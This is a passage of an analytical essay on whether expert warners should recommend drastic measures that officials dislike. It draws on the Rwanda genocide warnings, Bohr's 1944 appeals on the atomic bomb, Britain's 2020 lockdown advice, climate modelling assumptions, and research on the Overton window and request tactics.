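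A warning can be tailored to its recipient without weakening the recommendation. One of the most successful warnings that Meyer and his colleagues found described humanitarian suffering, then added that escalation would matter to evangelical Christians and could hurt the government's electoral chances. In the dam example, the engineer could still recommend draining the reservoir and also tell the minister how many voters live in the valley.

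Chiara De Franco, Meyer's co-author, applies the same reasoning to recommendations in an essay in Zapata, Abdulshafi and colleagues (2022), *Taking Stock of Early Warning for Atrocity Prevention*. She argues that warners should anticipate the difficulties their evidence, prediction and recommendations will raise for particular recipients, given what they believe and want. She also says that an organisation's culture can discourage plain speech. In a legalistic organisation, analysts may avoid the bold statement needed to warn of genocide, even when such a warning would be the most appropriate. Journalists and NGO staff may feel less constrained early in a crisis, and officials whose warnings through internal channels have failed sometimes leak reports or speak publicly later.

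De Franco adds that a good relationship between warners and recipients depends on regular, open meetings. None of the organisations she studied had adequate arrangements for these. Officials who first meet a warner when hearing an unthinkable proposal have little else on which to base their judgement.

### Why intelligence analysts avoid recommending policy

Intelligence agencies address this dilemma by holding that analysts should not recommend policy. An analyst who favours an air strike has a reason to exaggerate the threat that would justify it, so officials who oppose the strike have reason to suspect exaggeration. If analysts make no recommendations, officials on every side of an argument can use the same assessment. Analysts who have publicly recommended a measure may also find it hard to admit later that the threat has receded.

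Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for the Central Intelligence Agency's (CIA's) Sherman Kent Center, describes an older American doctrine that put a strict "wall of separation" between intelligence analysis and any support for policy. Davis, who had worked with the agency since 1956, thought the wall made analysts irrelevant in the name of protecting their integrity. He thought a warning should prevent or limit damage, so even an accurate prediction of an attack is of little use unless it helps officials decide and act.

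Davis proposed that analysts identify possible measures and evaluate their costs and benefits, while policymakers keep the responsibility to recommend and choose. Under this rule, an analyst could include draining the reservoir in a list of options for the minister, but would not recommend it.

The rule allows an analyst to put an unwelcome measure before officials without appearing to want it, but analysts have often held back. Davis reports that they usually discussed options orally, in briefings, telephone calls and meetings. They remained reluctant to put such analysis in writing, probably because they were unsure how policymaking worked and whether it was ethical to take part. Some 20 years earlier, a CIA deputy director had remarked that his analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own. Raising an option only by telephone exposes an analyst to less criticism,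 but it also makes the option easier for officials to drop, because nobody else will read about it.

Davis uses the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show that officials may fail to act adequately on a warning even when they believe it. In his reading of the public record, intelligence agencies warned in general terms that a major al-Qaeda attack inside the United States was increasingly likely, and senior officials believed them. Studies inside and outside government had begun to recommend measures such as tougher screening of air passengers. Yet officials did not take protective measures that matched the threat, because they were unwilling to accept the political and economic consequences. Davis reports that some observers called this an "inconvenient warning".

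If Davis is right, the analysts kept their warning credible by staying away from policy, but it produced no response. Davis was a CIA contractor at the time, though, and the agency had an interest in showing that it had given the warning. He also acknowledges the problem of hindsight. His evidence about officials' attitudes before the attacks is more useful here because it includes their complaints. Some felt that periodic warning reports took too little account of how wrenching it would be to shift defensive resources if officials took the warnings seriously. These officials objected to the disruption a remedy would cause, even though the analysts had not recommended one.

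Davis wanted policymakers to help choose which threats analysts study and which indicators they track, so that officials would recognise their own thinking in the result. He conceded that officials might then dominate the analysis, and cited disputes over Vietnam in the 1960s and Central America in the 1980s as reminders that people do not always keep the roles of analyst and policymaker apart. But he also cited a 1996 commission on American intelligence, which judged that policymakers ignoring analysis because analysts had too little connection with them was a bigger problem than close relations distorting it.

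*The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) also treats persuasion as part of an analyst's job. It derives seven principles of warning from the existing literature and consultations with experts, one of which is that warning seeks to persuade decision-makers and prompt distinct decisions. An analyst can do this without breaking the rule against recommending policy, for example by insisting that a president decide this week without saying which decision to make. The rule becomes harder to follow when officials have excluded the only measure the analyst thinks would work. Analysts can then press for a decision among options they expect to fail, or draw attention to the excluded measure and appear to recommend it.

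### Dallaire's warning from Rwanda

Roméo Dallaire, a Canadian general, commanded UNAMIR, the UN peacekeeping force that was supposed to monitor a peace agreement between Rwanda's government and a mainly Tutsi rebel movement. As a commander rather than an intelligence analyst, he had no reason to leave action to others. In January 1994 an informer told his force that extremists from the Hutu majority were stockpiling weapons in the capital, Kigali. The informer said his superiors had ordered him to register the city's Tutsi, and he suspected this was for their extermination. He also said his men could kill up to 1,000 of them in 20 minutes.

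Dallaire reported this to UN headquarters in New York and planned to seize the weapons. In a reply dated 11 January, headquarters rejected the operation because it "clearly goes beyond the mandate" that the Security Council had given the force. It told him instead to take the information to Rwanda's president and inform the American, Belgian and French ambassadors. The killing began on 7 April, and hundreds of thousands of people died.

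Twenty years later, 40 people, including many of the officials involved, met in The Hague to compare their recollections. According to the rapporteur's report, *International Decision-Making in the Age of Genocide* (2014), Iqbal Riza, who had drafted the reply, said the mandate clearly ruled out force except in self-defence. He also said that the recent killings of American and Pakistani peacekeepers in Somalia were "very much in our minds", and that officials feared armed action would leave the force in Rwanda overwhelmed too.

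According to this account, headquarters rejected the raid because it would use force. Officials had already decided, for legal reasons and after a recent disaster, that peacekeepers in Rwanda should not use force. Riza was defending a decision that had since become notorious, so he had reason to emphasise the constraints on him. But the mandate did exist, and headquarters cited it when refusing the raid.

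A later appeal helps to show whether officials objected to the remedy or to the messenger. Belgium's foreign minister, Willy Claes, visited Rwanda in February and concluded that "a new bloodbath" was likely unless the Security Council strengthened the mandate. Despite his seniority and his government's long involvement in the country, the UN Secretariat and the permanent members of the Security Council also dismissed his appeal. According to the conference report, they objected to the remedy rather than the prediction, arguing that the United States had never wanted more than 500 troops in the force, that enforcement was too dangerous because the UN never has as much power as the parties to a conflict, and that using force would mean taking sides.

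Money and great-power politics had limited the force from the start. Dallaire had recommended around 8,000 troops, officials in New York reduced this to between 5,000 and 5,500, and the Security Council authorised 2,548. Two weeks after the killing began, when the danger was no longer a prediction, the Council cut the authorised force to 270. Doubts about Dallaire's judgement do not easily explain that decision, and neither does the idea that a drastic proposal had discredited his warning.

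Weaknesses in Dallaire's position and evidence could also have made officials more cautious, but they were not the reason headquarters gave for refusing. He had arrived only in October, and he recalled "working fairly blind" because UN rules barred his force from having its own intelligence service. His message admitted that the informer's sudden change of heart might be a trap. He was also often at odds with Jacques-Roger Booh-Booh, the UN's senior civilian representative in Rwanda.

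"Impossible" here meant that the mandate did not allow the raid. Even that was debatable, because Colin Keating, New Zealand's ambassador to the UN, recalled that the Council had approved ambiguous language about helping to create a weapons-free zone in Kigali. Only the Council could have clarified or changed the mandate, but nobody showed it Dallaire's message. Riza said that the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, insisted that his own assistant handle all communication with the Council, so the peacekeeping department could not report to it directly. Judging by the failed Belgian appeal, the Council would probably have refused to change the mandate anyway.

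#### The problem of hindsight

It is also easy to overestimate how clear the warnings about Rwanda were. In *(Mis-)identifying Warnings and the Problem of Hindsight Bias* (2019), their chapter on the genocide, Meyer and his co-authors found that most of the sources later cited as warnings did not contain one. They distinguish indications, which are signs that something may happen, from warnings, which tell a recipient that it is likely and calls for a response. They argue that the record at the time was more ambiguous than critics of the UN have claimed.

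French diplomats feared as early as October 1990 that a rebel invasion could lead to the killing of 500,000 to 700,000 Tutsi. This fear was about what might follow an invasion, and the parties signed a peace agreement almost three years later, so it was a less precise forecast of the genocide than it appears in hindsight. Diplomats had come to trust the peace process. "We became believers," recalled Johan Swinnen, Belgium's ambassador to Rwanda.

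*Preventing the Bloodbath* gives the opposing view that Dallaire's secret intelligence was convincing enough for him to begin planning an intervention, and that his superiors restrained him because they felt that the major powers, especially the United States, lacked commitment. The two accounts conflict less over Dallaire's message than over the Rwandan warnings as a whole. His message identified a threat, gave its source and proposed a response, which puts it much closer to a real warning than most of the documents people cite. However, it described only weapons and a suspected plan in one city. Officials in New York did not know they were reading about preparations for a nationwide genocide, and we cannot infer from what happened in April how certain they should have been in January.

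### Bohr's approach to Churchill and Roosevelt

In 1944 Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist advising the British and American atomic bomb project, warned both countries' leaders that he expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb eventually and a dangerous arms race to follow the war. He recommended telling the Soviet government about the project before the bomb was ready, without revealing how to make it, and opening talks on international control.

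The two governments had already committed themselves to the opposite course in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which each promised not to pass information about the project to anyone else without the other's consent. Both leaders also regarded the bomb as a wartime secret and, increasingly, as an advantage to hold after the war.

When Bohr met Winston Churchill in May 1944, Churchill spent much of the meeting arguing with his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, and Bohr, who spoke quietly and in long, qualified sentences, struggled to make his case. According to the British physicist R. V. Jones, who spoke to Bohr afterwards, Churchill thought the new weapon was just a bigger bomb and made no difference to the principles of war. So Churchill seems to have rejected Bohr's warning as well as his recommendations. He may have dismissed the danger because he disliked the recommendations,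 which is known as solution aversion, or Bohr may have failed to explain the danger.

Franklin Roosevelt was far more welcoming. When Bohr saw him in August, the president listened for over an hour and seemed to agree that someone should approach the Soviet Union. Bohr left hopeful. In September, however, Roosevelt and Churchill met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York state, and initialled a memorandum that rejected telling the world about the project as a step towards international control. It also called for inquiries into Bohr's activities and steps to ensure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill wrote to Cherwell that Bohr should perhaps be confined, or at least made to see that he was "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

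Bohr clearly lost Churchill's trust. His recommendation contributed to this, because a person who wanted to help the Soviet Union would also have urged Britain and America to tell Moscow about the bomb. But Churchill had other grounds for suspicion. Bohr had discussed the project with Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice not officially entitled to know about it, and had received a letter from the physicist Pyotr Kapitza inviting him to settle in the Soviet Union. Bohr had shown his harmless reply to British security officials before sending it. Cherwell and others defended him, and he was not arrested.

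Churchill had already rejected much the same proposal from someone he trusted, which helps separate his reaction to the proposal from his reaction to Bohr. In March 1944, two months before Churchill met Bohr, Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for Britain's part in the project, suggested that the government consider telling the Soviet Union about the bomb and inviting it to collaborate on international control. Churchill wrote "on no account" in the margin, but he did not accuse Anderson of being a security risk.

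A clearer or better-connected speaker than Bohr might have escaped suspicion, but probably would not have changed Churchill's policy. Such a speaker might have had more influence on Roosevelt, who had no settled objection when he met Bohr, and who gave way or changed his mind only when he was alone with Churchill. Bohr had no representative at Hyde Park, and the memorandum records the decision but not the arguments, so we do not know whether Roosevelt ever meant to act on the proposal or was only being polite to a famous visitor.

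## What is lost when warners leave out the measure they think is needed?

Dallaire and Bohr asked for what they thought necessary, and officials refused. A warner who leaves out the measure avoids that refusal, but officials are then unlikely to prepare for the measure. If they later come to accept it, they may have to improvise.

Britain improvised a national lockdown in March 2020. Scientists and politicians still argue about whether the government's advisers had censored themselves by leaving out a measure they thought necessary because they expected ministers to reject it. Climate scientists have had a similar argument about the scenarios they give to governments.

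### Britain's pandemic advice in early 2020

The government took most of its scientific advice on the coronavirus from the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which brought together epidemiologists, behavioural scientists and other experts. *Coronavirus* (2021), by the House of Commons Health and Social Care, and Science and Technology Committees, is the fullest parliamentary account of that advice.

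Ministers had a serious warning by the end of January. Matt Hancock, the health secretary, had asked for a worst-case planning figure and was given 820,000 deaths. *The Lancet* had published three papers from China on a dangerous new pneumonia, and a third of the patients they reported had needed intensive care. On 24 February the World Health Organization, reporting on a mission to China, urged countries to search exhaustively for cases, isolate them and quarantine their close contacts.

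British planners had assumed a flu pandemic and aimed to slow the virus, not to stop it. If the same infections are spread over more months, fewer patients need a hospital bed at once, although most people still catch the disease. The government's action plan of 3 March mentioned school closures, more working from home and fewer large gatherings, but did not consider ending all non-essential contact.

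SAGE's advice of 5 March was just as gradual. It supported isolating people with symptoms, and then their households, within one to two weeks. People over 65 or with medical conditions would start distancing from others roughly two weeks after that. A paper for the meeting from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine argued with moderate confidence that measures which cut transmission substantially should come later, though before the peak. One reason was that a country which curbed its epidemic in the spring should still expect a larger one in late summer.

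Officials and advisers also assumed that the public would struggle to keep to restrictions for long. On 9 March Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, told a press conference that if restrictions began too early, people would "understandably get fatigued" and find it hard to keep going. The next day SAGE called for a balance between measures that would work well in theory and measures the public could "feasibly and safely adopt" for long periods. Hancock later told the committees that the clear advice at the time was that people would put up with a lockdown only for a limited period. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, went further, saying officials had assumed the British would accept neither a lockdown nor East Asian-style contact tracing.

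The evidence for this assumption was thin. Robert West, one of the government's behavioural advisers, said there was "no science behind the idea of behavioural fatigue", according to The Independent's *Government delayed lockdown over fears of ‘behavioural fatigue’*, though he did not blame Whitty for raising an idea that sounded like common sense. Oliver (2020), in *Separating behavioural science from the herd*, defended the weaker claim that people could reasonably be expected to find a strict lockdown hard to follow eventually. But a government could accept Oliver's point and still lock down early, because a lockdown may be worth having even if people will tolerate it for only two months.

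Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March, the day Whitty spoke about fatigue. Spain followed on 14 March, the Netherlands on 15 March and France on 16 March. Neil Ferguson, who led the modelling team at Imperial College London and took part in SAGE, told *The Times* in December 2020 that he and his colleagues had watched China's lockdown and thought a European government could not get away with one. When Italy imposed one, he said, they realised it was possible.

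On 13 March SAGE still agreed unanimously that trying to suppress the virus completely would cause a second peak. That evening Cummings and a colleague in Downing Street went through graphs showing that, even in the best case, demand on the National Health Service (NHS) under the official plan would exceed its capacity several times over. By Cummings's account, they told the prime minister, Boris Johnson, the next day that he would have to lock the country down, that no plan for doing so existed, and that SAGE had not modelled it.

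On 16 March SAGE considered a paper from Ferguson's team, which estimated that an unchecked epidemic would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain. SAGE's modellers had also realised that cases were doubling every three days, faster than they had thought. SAGE advised the government to add more social distancing as soon as possible. It also agreed to base its advice on the NHS's needs and the modelling rather than on the limited evidence about whether people would comply, so in effect it stopped ruling out measures by guessing what the public would tolerate.

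Johnson announced the lockdown on 23 March. People followed the rules more closely, and for longer, than advisers had expected. The committees accepted that the earlier doubts may have been reasonable, since even in wartime no British government had made it a crime for people to meet. But they concluded that the doubts were "a poor guide to policy" if they had delayed the lockdown.

### The cost of a week

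In June 2020 Ferguson told the Science and Technology Committee that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut the final death toll "by at least a half". He later called the delay the "biggest mistake" of Britain's pandemic, according to Times Higher Education's *Neil Ferguson*. In November 2025 the official pandemic inquiry, chaired by Hallett, reached a similar figure. Its *Module 2 Report* put the reduction at 48% of deaths in England up to 1 July 2020, or about 23,000 people.

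A week made such a difference because the epidemic was growing exponentially. If cases double every three days, a week's delay multiplies them by about five. The estimated effect on deaths is smaller, presumably because many people were already seeing less of each other before 23 March. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so these estimates depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved.

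The estimate also does not measure the harm done when advisers left lockdown out of their advice. A lockdown one week earlier would have begun on 16 March, the day SAGE asked for more restrictions as soon as possible. To meet that date, ministers would have had to act within hours, using a plan they did not have. Part of the delay therefore came before the advice and part after it, so the 23,000 deaths cannot be divided neatly between advisers and ministers.

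The lack of a lockdown plan is easier to connect to the earlier silence about lockdown. Hallett criticised all four governments of the United Kingdom for failing to anticipate that they might need one, and wrote that they should have worked out from the start how to impose and lift restrictions. They had not properly examined what closing schools would do to children, or what isolation would do to vulnerable people. In evidence to the inquiry, quoted by UnHerd, Edinburgh University epidemiologist Mark Woolhouse described lockdown as "contrived in real time". There were no guidelines for when to start one and no clear expectations of what it would achieve.

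Hallett also thought that the lockdown might have been shorter, and conceivably unnecessary, if Johnson had introduced the restrictions of 16 March when there were fewer cases. Those restrictions stopped short of ordering people to stay at home. If ministers had begun discussing a lockdown in February, even those determined to avoid one could have benefited, because they would have seen what they risked by postponing the milder steps. That is an inference, and they might equally have dismissed the idea.

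### Did the advisers censor themselves?

Advisers are not censoring themselves when they leave out a measure they think would fail. Many of SAGE's scientists had reason to doubt lockdowns because they expected infections to rise again once the restrictions ended, as most people would still have no immunity. Later in 2020, in Imperial College London's *Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson explained that restrictions "only work for as long as they are in force". If a lockdown in March only moved the deaths to the following winter, when hospitals are busiest, it could do more harm than good.

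The committees replied that postponing infections was valuable in itself. Delay would have given researchers time to develop vaccines and treatments, and officials time to build a system for testing and tracing. This argument is strong in hindsight, but in March 2020 nobody could promise a vaccine, let alone one by December.

The advisers' beliefs about feasibility seem to have mattered earlier, when they were deciding what to study. Scientists do little modelling of a measure that seems inconceivable, and without modelling they have few grounds for concluding that it is necessary. An adviser in that position can honestly report that the evidence doesn't support a lockdown. This problem is harder to correct than deliberate self-censorship, because the adviser has no hidden opinion for a minister to ask about.

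In *How the government failed on behavioural science during the pandemic*, Pagel points out that SAGE itself recommended lockdown measures no more than a week before 23 March. She thinks the mistaken idea that people would tire of restrictions probably delayed serious consideration of lockdown, but we cannot know whether a better understanding of behaviour would have changed the date.

Questioning the plan was uncomfortable. In a witness statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), one adviser recalled that he and his colleagues had questioned the limited ambition of the "delay" phase, but were "quietly dismissed as not really understanding the science". This made them seem less competent, a penalty that did not have to come from an official. Cummings said he was frightened of telling the prime minister that the official plan was wrong, because everyone had told him that the alternative would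 be five times worse in the winter. Hancock suspected that people without symptoms were spreading the virus, and regretted not overruling scientists who doubted it.

Even the most senior advisers were reluctant to move first. According to the BBC, Hallett's report found that Whitty "did not wish the UK to be the first country to abandon containment", the earlier policy of trying to stop the virus from spreading in Britain. He thought it best to wait until the World Health Organization had accepted that there was a pandemic. Caviola and colleagues similarly found in their experiments on false alarms that people were much more willing to warn once others had done so.

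Ministers still share responsibility, because they received the worst-case figures in January and could have asked what it would take to stop the virus, whether or not their advisers had raised it. Hallett called February "a lost month" and blamed the governments for it. But the committees found that in the first three months ministers had accepted and carried out the scientific advice they received, and that the similarity of views between advisers and government was a sign of groupthink. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, told Parliament on 25 March that the two sides had not disagreed significantly on anything material. If that is right, ministers never received a recommendation for an earlier lockdown, so they did not suppress one.

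In September 2020 SAGE advised a "circuit breaker", a two-week lockdown to bring infections back to a manageable level. Ministers refused and relied on local restrictions, then imposed a second national lockdown on 5 November. Hallett believes that a circuit breaker in September would have made the second lockdown shorter and milder, and might have prevented it. The committees had been less sure, because a more infectious variant may already have been spreading and Wales still needed further restrictions in December after trying a circuit breaker.

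The September advice was candid, and ministers still did not adopt the measure, but the advice made them responsible for that decision. They knew what they were turning down, and Parliament could later compare their decision with the advice. When Parliament examined the spring decisions, it had to work out whether anyone had offered ministers the choice.

### The view that lockdown was a mistake

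Some experts think Britain should never have locked down. Johan Giesecke, a former state epidemiologist of Sweden, argued in an April 2020 interview with UnHerd (2020) that the policy was wrong and that the Imperial team's estimate of deaths was far too pessimistic. Sweden had asked people to change their behaviour without ordering them to stay at home. Ferguson replied, also in UnHerd, that most epidemiologists agreed with him, and that infections and deaths were still rising in Sweden but falling in Britain.

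Hallett's inquiry agreed with Ferguson about the decision of 23 March. According to The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, the inquiry rejected the criticism that governments were wrong to impose a lockdown, because without one the growth in infections would have caused an unacceptable loss of life. But Hallett wrote that lockdowns did lasting damage to children, the economy and people's mental health, and that governments should avoid them if at all possible.

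The historian Lawrence Freedman offers a more moderate defence of the early advice. He told The Political Quarterly that between 9 and 16 March the scientists were looking for a policy that would not shut down the whole economy, which was "not an unreasonable thing to try and do". Looking for the least damaging adequate measure is part of an adviser's job, but these advisers did not find out until mid-March that the gentler measures were inadequate.

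If Giesecke is right, the advisers' earlier silence did less harm, and perhaps some good. But even opponents of lockdown had reason to want it discussed in February. Ministers would have had weeks to hear the case against it and learn what it would do to schools and businesses. Instead they chose it in a few days, when they believed they had no alternative.

### Climate scenarios that governments can accept

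Critics have accused climate advisers of finding modelling assumptions that made a politically acceptable policy look sufficient, rather than of staying silent.

Governments agreed in 2010 to keep global warming below 2°C. Warming depends roughly on total carbon dioxide emissions, so a temperature limit implies an emissions budget. Suppose, for illustration, that the remaining budget equals 25 years of emissions at today's rate. If emissions fall in a straight line, the world has 50 years to bring them to zero. If governments wait ten years before starting, only 15 years' worth is left, and emissions must then reach zero in 30 years.

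A modeller can report that governments now need to cut emissions much faster, which they will not want to hear. Or the modeller can assume that people will later remove carbon dioxide from the air, for example by growing plants, burning them for energy and burying the gas released. If the modeller assumes that these "negative emissions" will remove ten years' worth of emissions, the budget returns to 25 years' worth and the deadline to 50 years. The delay then appears harmless, provided that somebody eventually builds the technology on an enormous scale.

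In *Duality in climate science* (2015), Kevin Anderson, a professor of energy and climate change at Manchester University, accused fellow researchers of leaving out the measures they thought were needed. He argued that scenarios for politically palatable cuts relied on speculative negative emissions or assumed that emissions had begun to fall on a past date, when they had not. A summary by FDSD, a charity concerned with democracy and sustainable development, quotes his charge that modellers were "self-censoring" their research. He wanted scientists to make their assumptions transparent and reasoned, however uncomfortable the conclusions were for politicians.

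Oliver Geden, a political scientist at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs in Berlin, made a related complaint in *Climate advisers must maintain integrity* (2015). He warned that governments were weakening their climate target while advisers came under pressure to make the facts fit. King, reporting on the article for Climate Home, quotes him accusing advisers of "spreading false optimism" instead of defending their findings.

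Anderson wanted politicians to consider much deeper and earlier cuts, whereas Geden wanted them to face the possibility that their policies would miss the target. But on both critics' accounts, politicians could believe that slow progress was compatible with 2°C. Advice that allows this belief can mislead more than silence does, because a minister who has no scenario may at least ask for one.

Other scientists rejected the charge. Stefan Rahmstorf, a climatologist at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, said that Geden's claim "simply disagrees with what most scientific assessments have shown", in a remark that a reader posted beneath *Geden in nature* (von Storch, 2015). Modellers can also answer that a scenario describes what would happen if a technology worked at a certain scale, not that the technology will work.

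A broader defence is that judging feasibility is part of giving good advice. A plan that no government will carry out prevents no warming, and advisers who ignore this leave ministers to judge feasibility with less information. Jewell and Cherp try to judge it properly by studying the burdens that countries can bear. Geden himself, in a paper for his institute, wrote that expertise should ideally be both scientifically sound and politically viable, and that the two standards may conflict. Geden and his critics therefore agree that feasibility matters. The problem arises when an adviser builds a guess about politics into a technical result, where the minister cannot see or challenge it.

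Scientists can also understate the danger itself. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argued that climate scientists tend towards "erring on the side of least drama". They reviewed evidence that assessments had underestimated several effects of greenhouse gases, and discussed predictions about Arctic ozone and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. They suggested that the causes include scientific norms such as restraint and dispassion. A scientist who follows those norms may moderate an alarming forecast without thinking about ministers, so the tendency alone is not evidence that scientists censor themselves about remedies.

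The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, now handles feasibility more openly. Its rules require reports to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Its 2022 report on cutting emissions assessed the feasibility of different measures on technological, economic, social, institutional and other grounds. It also set out contrasting pathways, including one that relies heavily on negative emissions and one that relies on using much less energy, so readers can compare their assumptions. This answers part of Anderson's complaint. But the IPCC had reported in 2018 that every pathway it assessed for holding warming to 1.5°C, with little or no overshoot, used some carbon dioxide removal. Governments also approve the summaries for policymakers line by line, which gives them a say in how the authors present the results.

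### Comparing candour with restraint

Suppose the engineer in the dam example can ask the minister either to lower the water by two metres or to drain the reservoir. The figures in the table are invented. A "hearing" means the minister seriously considers the request, and the last column is the chances multiplied by the effect.

| Request | Chance of a hearing | Chance of adoption if heard | Cut in risk if adopted | Expected cut in risk |
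|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the water | 60% | 50% | 10% | 3% |
| Drain the reservoir | 40% | 10% | 80% | 3.2% |

The drastic request has a slightly higher expected benefit than the modest one, although the minister is less likely to listen to it and very unlikely to agree. Its overall chance of success is only 4%, compared with 30% for the modest request, but it does eight times as much good if it succeeds. The difference is too small to rely on, because the modest request would be better if the minister's chance of adopting the drastic one after hearing it were 9% instead of 10%.

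The example so far allows the engineer only one request, but in practice a minister who refuses to drain the reservoir may still agree to lower the water. Suppose 100 such engineers ask for the reservoir to be drained, and 40 get a hearing and 4 succeed. If the 36 who were heard but refused then ask for the water to be lowered, 18 of them succeed. Each of the 4 successes cuts the risk by 80% and each of the 18 cuts it by 10%, so the average cut across all 100 engineers is 5%. Asking for the drastic measure first now reduces the risk by two percentage points more than asking for the modest one.

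With the fallback, each hearing yields an expected cut of 12.5%, so the drastic request is better unless its chance of a hearing falls below 24%. The engineer could therefore lose a good deal of credibility and still do better by being candid. But if the chance of adoption falls below about 3%, the modest request is better even with the fallback, because the engineer loses hearings and gains almost nothing in return.

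These results cover only one danger and one engineer. Suppose the engineer will later warn the same minister about other dams, each time asking for a modest measure. If the request to drain the reservoir permanently lowers the chance of a hearing from 60% to 40%, the expected cut from each later warning falls from 3% to 2%. When the dams are equally dangerous, the losses on two later warnings cancel the two-point advantage of asking to drain the reservoir, and a third makes it better to leave that request out. An adviser who expects to give dozens of warnings therefore has more reason to be cautious than one who expects to give only one.

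A drastic request may also hurt the engineer's colleagues. If ten other engineers are each warning about a different dam, and the request lowers each one's chance of a hearing from 60% to 56%, each loses 0.2 points, and their combined loss cancels the two-point lead. If they are all warning about the same dam, their losses cannot be added up, because the minister can lower its water only once. A drastic request might instead help colleagues by making their own requests look moderate.

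The table also ignores the harm done by the remedy. The candid engineer gets the reservoir drained 4% of the time, and a winter without electricity does harm whether or not the dam was about to fail. If we ignore the harm of lowering the water, the candid engineer's two-point lead disappears once draining does more than half as much harm as the danger is expected to do. That is a high threshold for a dam that will almost certainly fail above a town. For a dam with a 5% chance of failing, the lead remains only if draining does less than 2.5% of the harm of a flood.

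But a refusal may not be final. Suppose a hearing prompts officials to draw up a plan for draining the reservoir, and having the plan raises by five percentage points the chance that they drain it after a later scare. This adds roughly 1.4 points to the value of the drastic request. When the Covid scare came in March 2020, opinion changed within days, but British officials had no comparable plan ready.

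## Can a proposal outside the accepted range widen it?

Lockdown became acceptable in Britain because Italy had imposed one and cases kept doubling, not because anyone had spent years proposing it. But people who favour drastic measures often argue that a proposal can itself change what governments will accept. If they are right, an engineer who asks the minister to drain the reservoir may do some good even if the minister refuses, because the next person to ask will get a better reception.

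People who say that a proposal "shifts the Overton window" may mean that sustained argument changes what the public believes and politicians then follow, that a large request makes a smaller one look reasonable, or that radical groups win support for moderate groups with a related aim. Only the first claim is Overton's own. It is also the best supported, but it describes a process that usually takes years.

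### Argument that changes public opinion

The Mackinac Center's *What is the Overton Window* uses drunk driving to show how long it can take to widen the accepted range. Campaigners spent decades arguing for tough penalties, which are now law in all 50 American states. A politician who proposed weakening them would be very unpopular.

For this to work, argument has to change opinion, and opinion has to change policy. There is some evidence for both. Researchers who showed people videos about carbon taxes found that strong opposition to the tax fell considerably and was still lower in a follow-up survey. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro (1983) compared changes in American public opinion between 1935 and 1979 with changes in policy. When both had changed, policy had moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time.

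That is better than the half we would expect by chance, but it does not show that opinion always moved first. Gabriel Lenz (2012) found that voters often adopt the policies of politicians they already support, so a politician who endorses an unpopular measure may lead some voters to support it. Overton's colleagues consider this rare.

Politicians may also overestimate how many votes an unusual position would lose them. Strength In Numbers (2026), an American newsletter about polling, reports an experiment by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla in which candidates who moved to the "elite middle" on issues gained only one or two percentage points in vote margin. Every voter in the experiment knew where the candidates stood, and the newsletter suggests the gain in a real campaign would be half as large or less. The experiment did not test anything like blacking out a capital city, which might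 lose a minister far more support.

The Overton window is hard to test as an explanation of why policy changes. If we infer which policies were inside the window from the ones politicians adopted, no evidence could disprove the theory. A fair test would measure which policies politicians thought they could support, then check whether arguing for a measure changed this more than events did. A shift in the window also doesn't show that the new policy is sound. The Mackinac Center accepts that mistakes can move the window, and suggests that the false belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction increased support for the war.

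A warner with little time cannot rely on this process. If the dam will probably fail within a year, a campaign that makes draining the reservoir acceptable in ten years will not help the people below it, though it may help people below other dams.

### A large request followed by a smaller one

The Center for New Liberalism's *The Myth of the Overton Window* identifies two benefits that activists expect from extreme proposals. First, someone who starts with a high demand may end up with more after a compromise. Second, a milder policy looks moderate by comparison. Its example is the public option, a government health insurance plan that Americans could choose instead of a private one. This was a radical idea two decades ago, but it looks moderate beside Medicare for All, which would give everyone government insurance.

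The psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1975) tested the bargaining tactic on students at Arizona State University. They first asked students to spend two hours a week for at least two years as unpaid counsellors to young offenders. Everyone refused. When the researchers then asked the same students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, half agreed. Among students who were asked only about the zoo trip, 17% agreed.

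Cialdini and colleagues also described the two-year commitment to some students without asking them to make it, and then asked about the zoo. If comparison alone explained the result, these students should have agreed about as often as those who had refused the large request. Only six of 24 (25%) agreed, compared with twelve of 24 in the group that had refused the large request.

In a second experiment, 56% of students agreed to the smaller request when the same person made both requests, and 32% agreed when they heard only the smaller one. When one person made the larger request and another made the smaller one, about 11% agreed. Cialdini and colleagues concluded that the tactic works mainly because people feel they should return the concession when a requester asks for less.

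Genschow and colleagues (2021) repeated the first experiment and got a similar result. But when O'Keefe and Hale (1998) combined earlier studies, the average effect was small. It was larger when the same person made both requests, with no delay between them and for a good cause. Feeley and colleagues (2012) reviewed the research and found that the tactic made people more likely to say yes, but did not reliably make them more likely to do what they had agreed to.

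These results give little support to the idea that one group's extreme demand helps another group's modest one. If the engineer asks for the reservoir to be drained and a colleague then asks for the water to be lowered by two metres, the colleague has conceded nothing, so the minister has no concession to return. The tactic is better suited to cases where the engineer makes both requests. But if the engineer retreats quickly, the minister may think that draining was never necessary. Ministers also bargain regularly and have to defend their decisions in public, so they may feel less pressure to return a concession than a student stopped on the way to class.

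People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just seen. This effect, called anchoring, could make a modest request look smaller even if nobody concedes anything. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a rigged wheel of fortune, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median answer was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered set of experiments with 1,968 participants, found that more extreme anchors had larger effects.

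A minister deciding how far to lower the water is also choosing a number, so a request for 40 metres might lead to a compromise of five metres where a request for five would have led to two. But in most anchoring experiments, the people giving estimates have no stake in the answer, and the experiments do not show that a government will accept a kind of measure it has ruled out.

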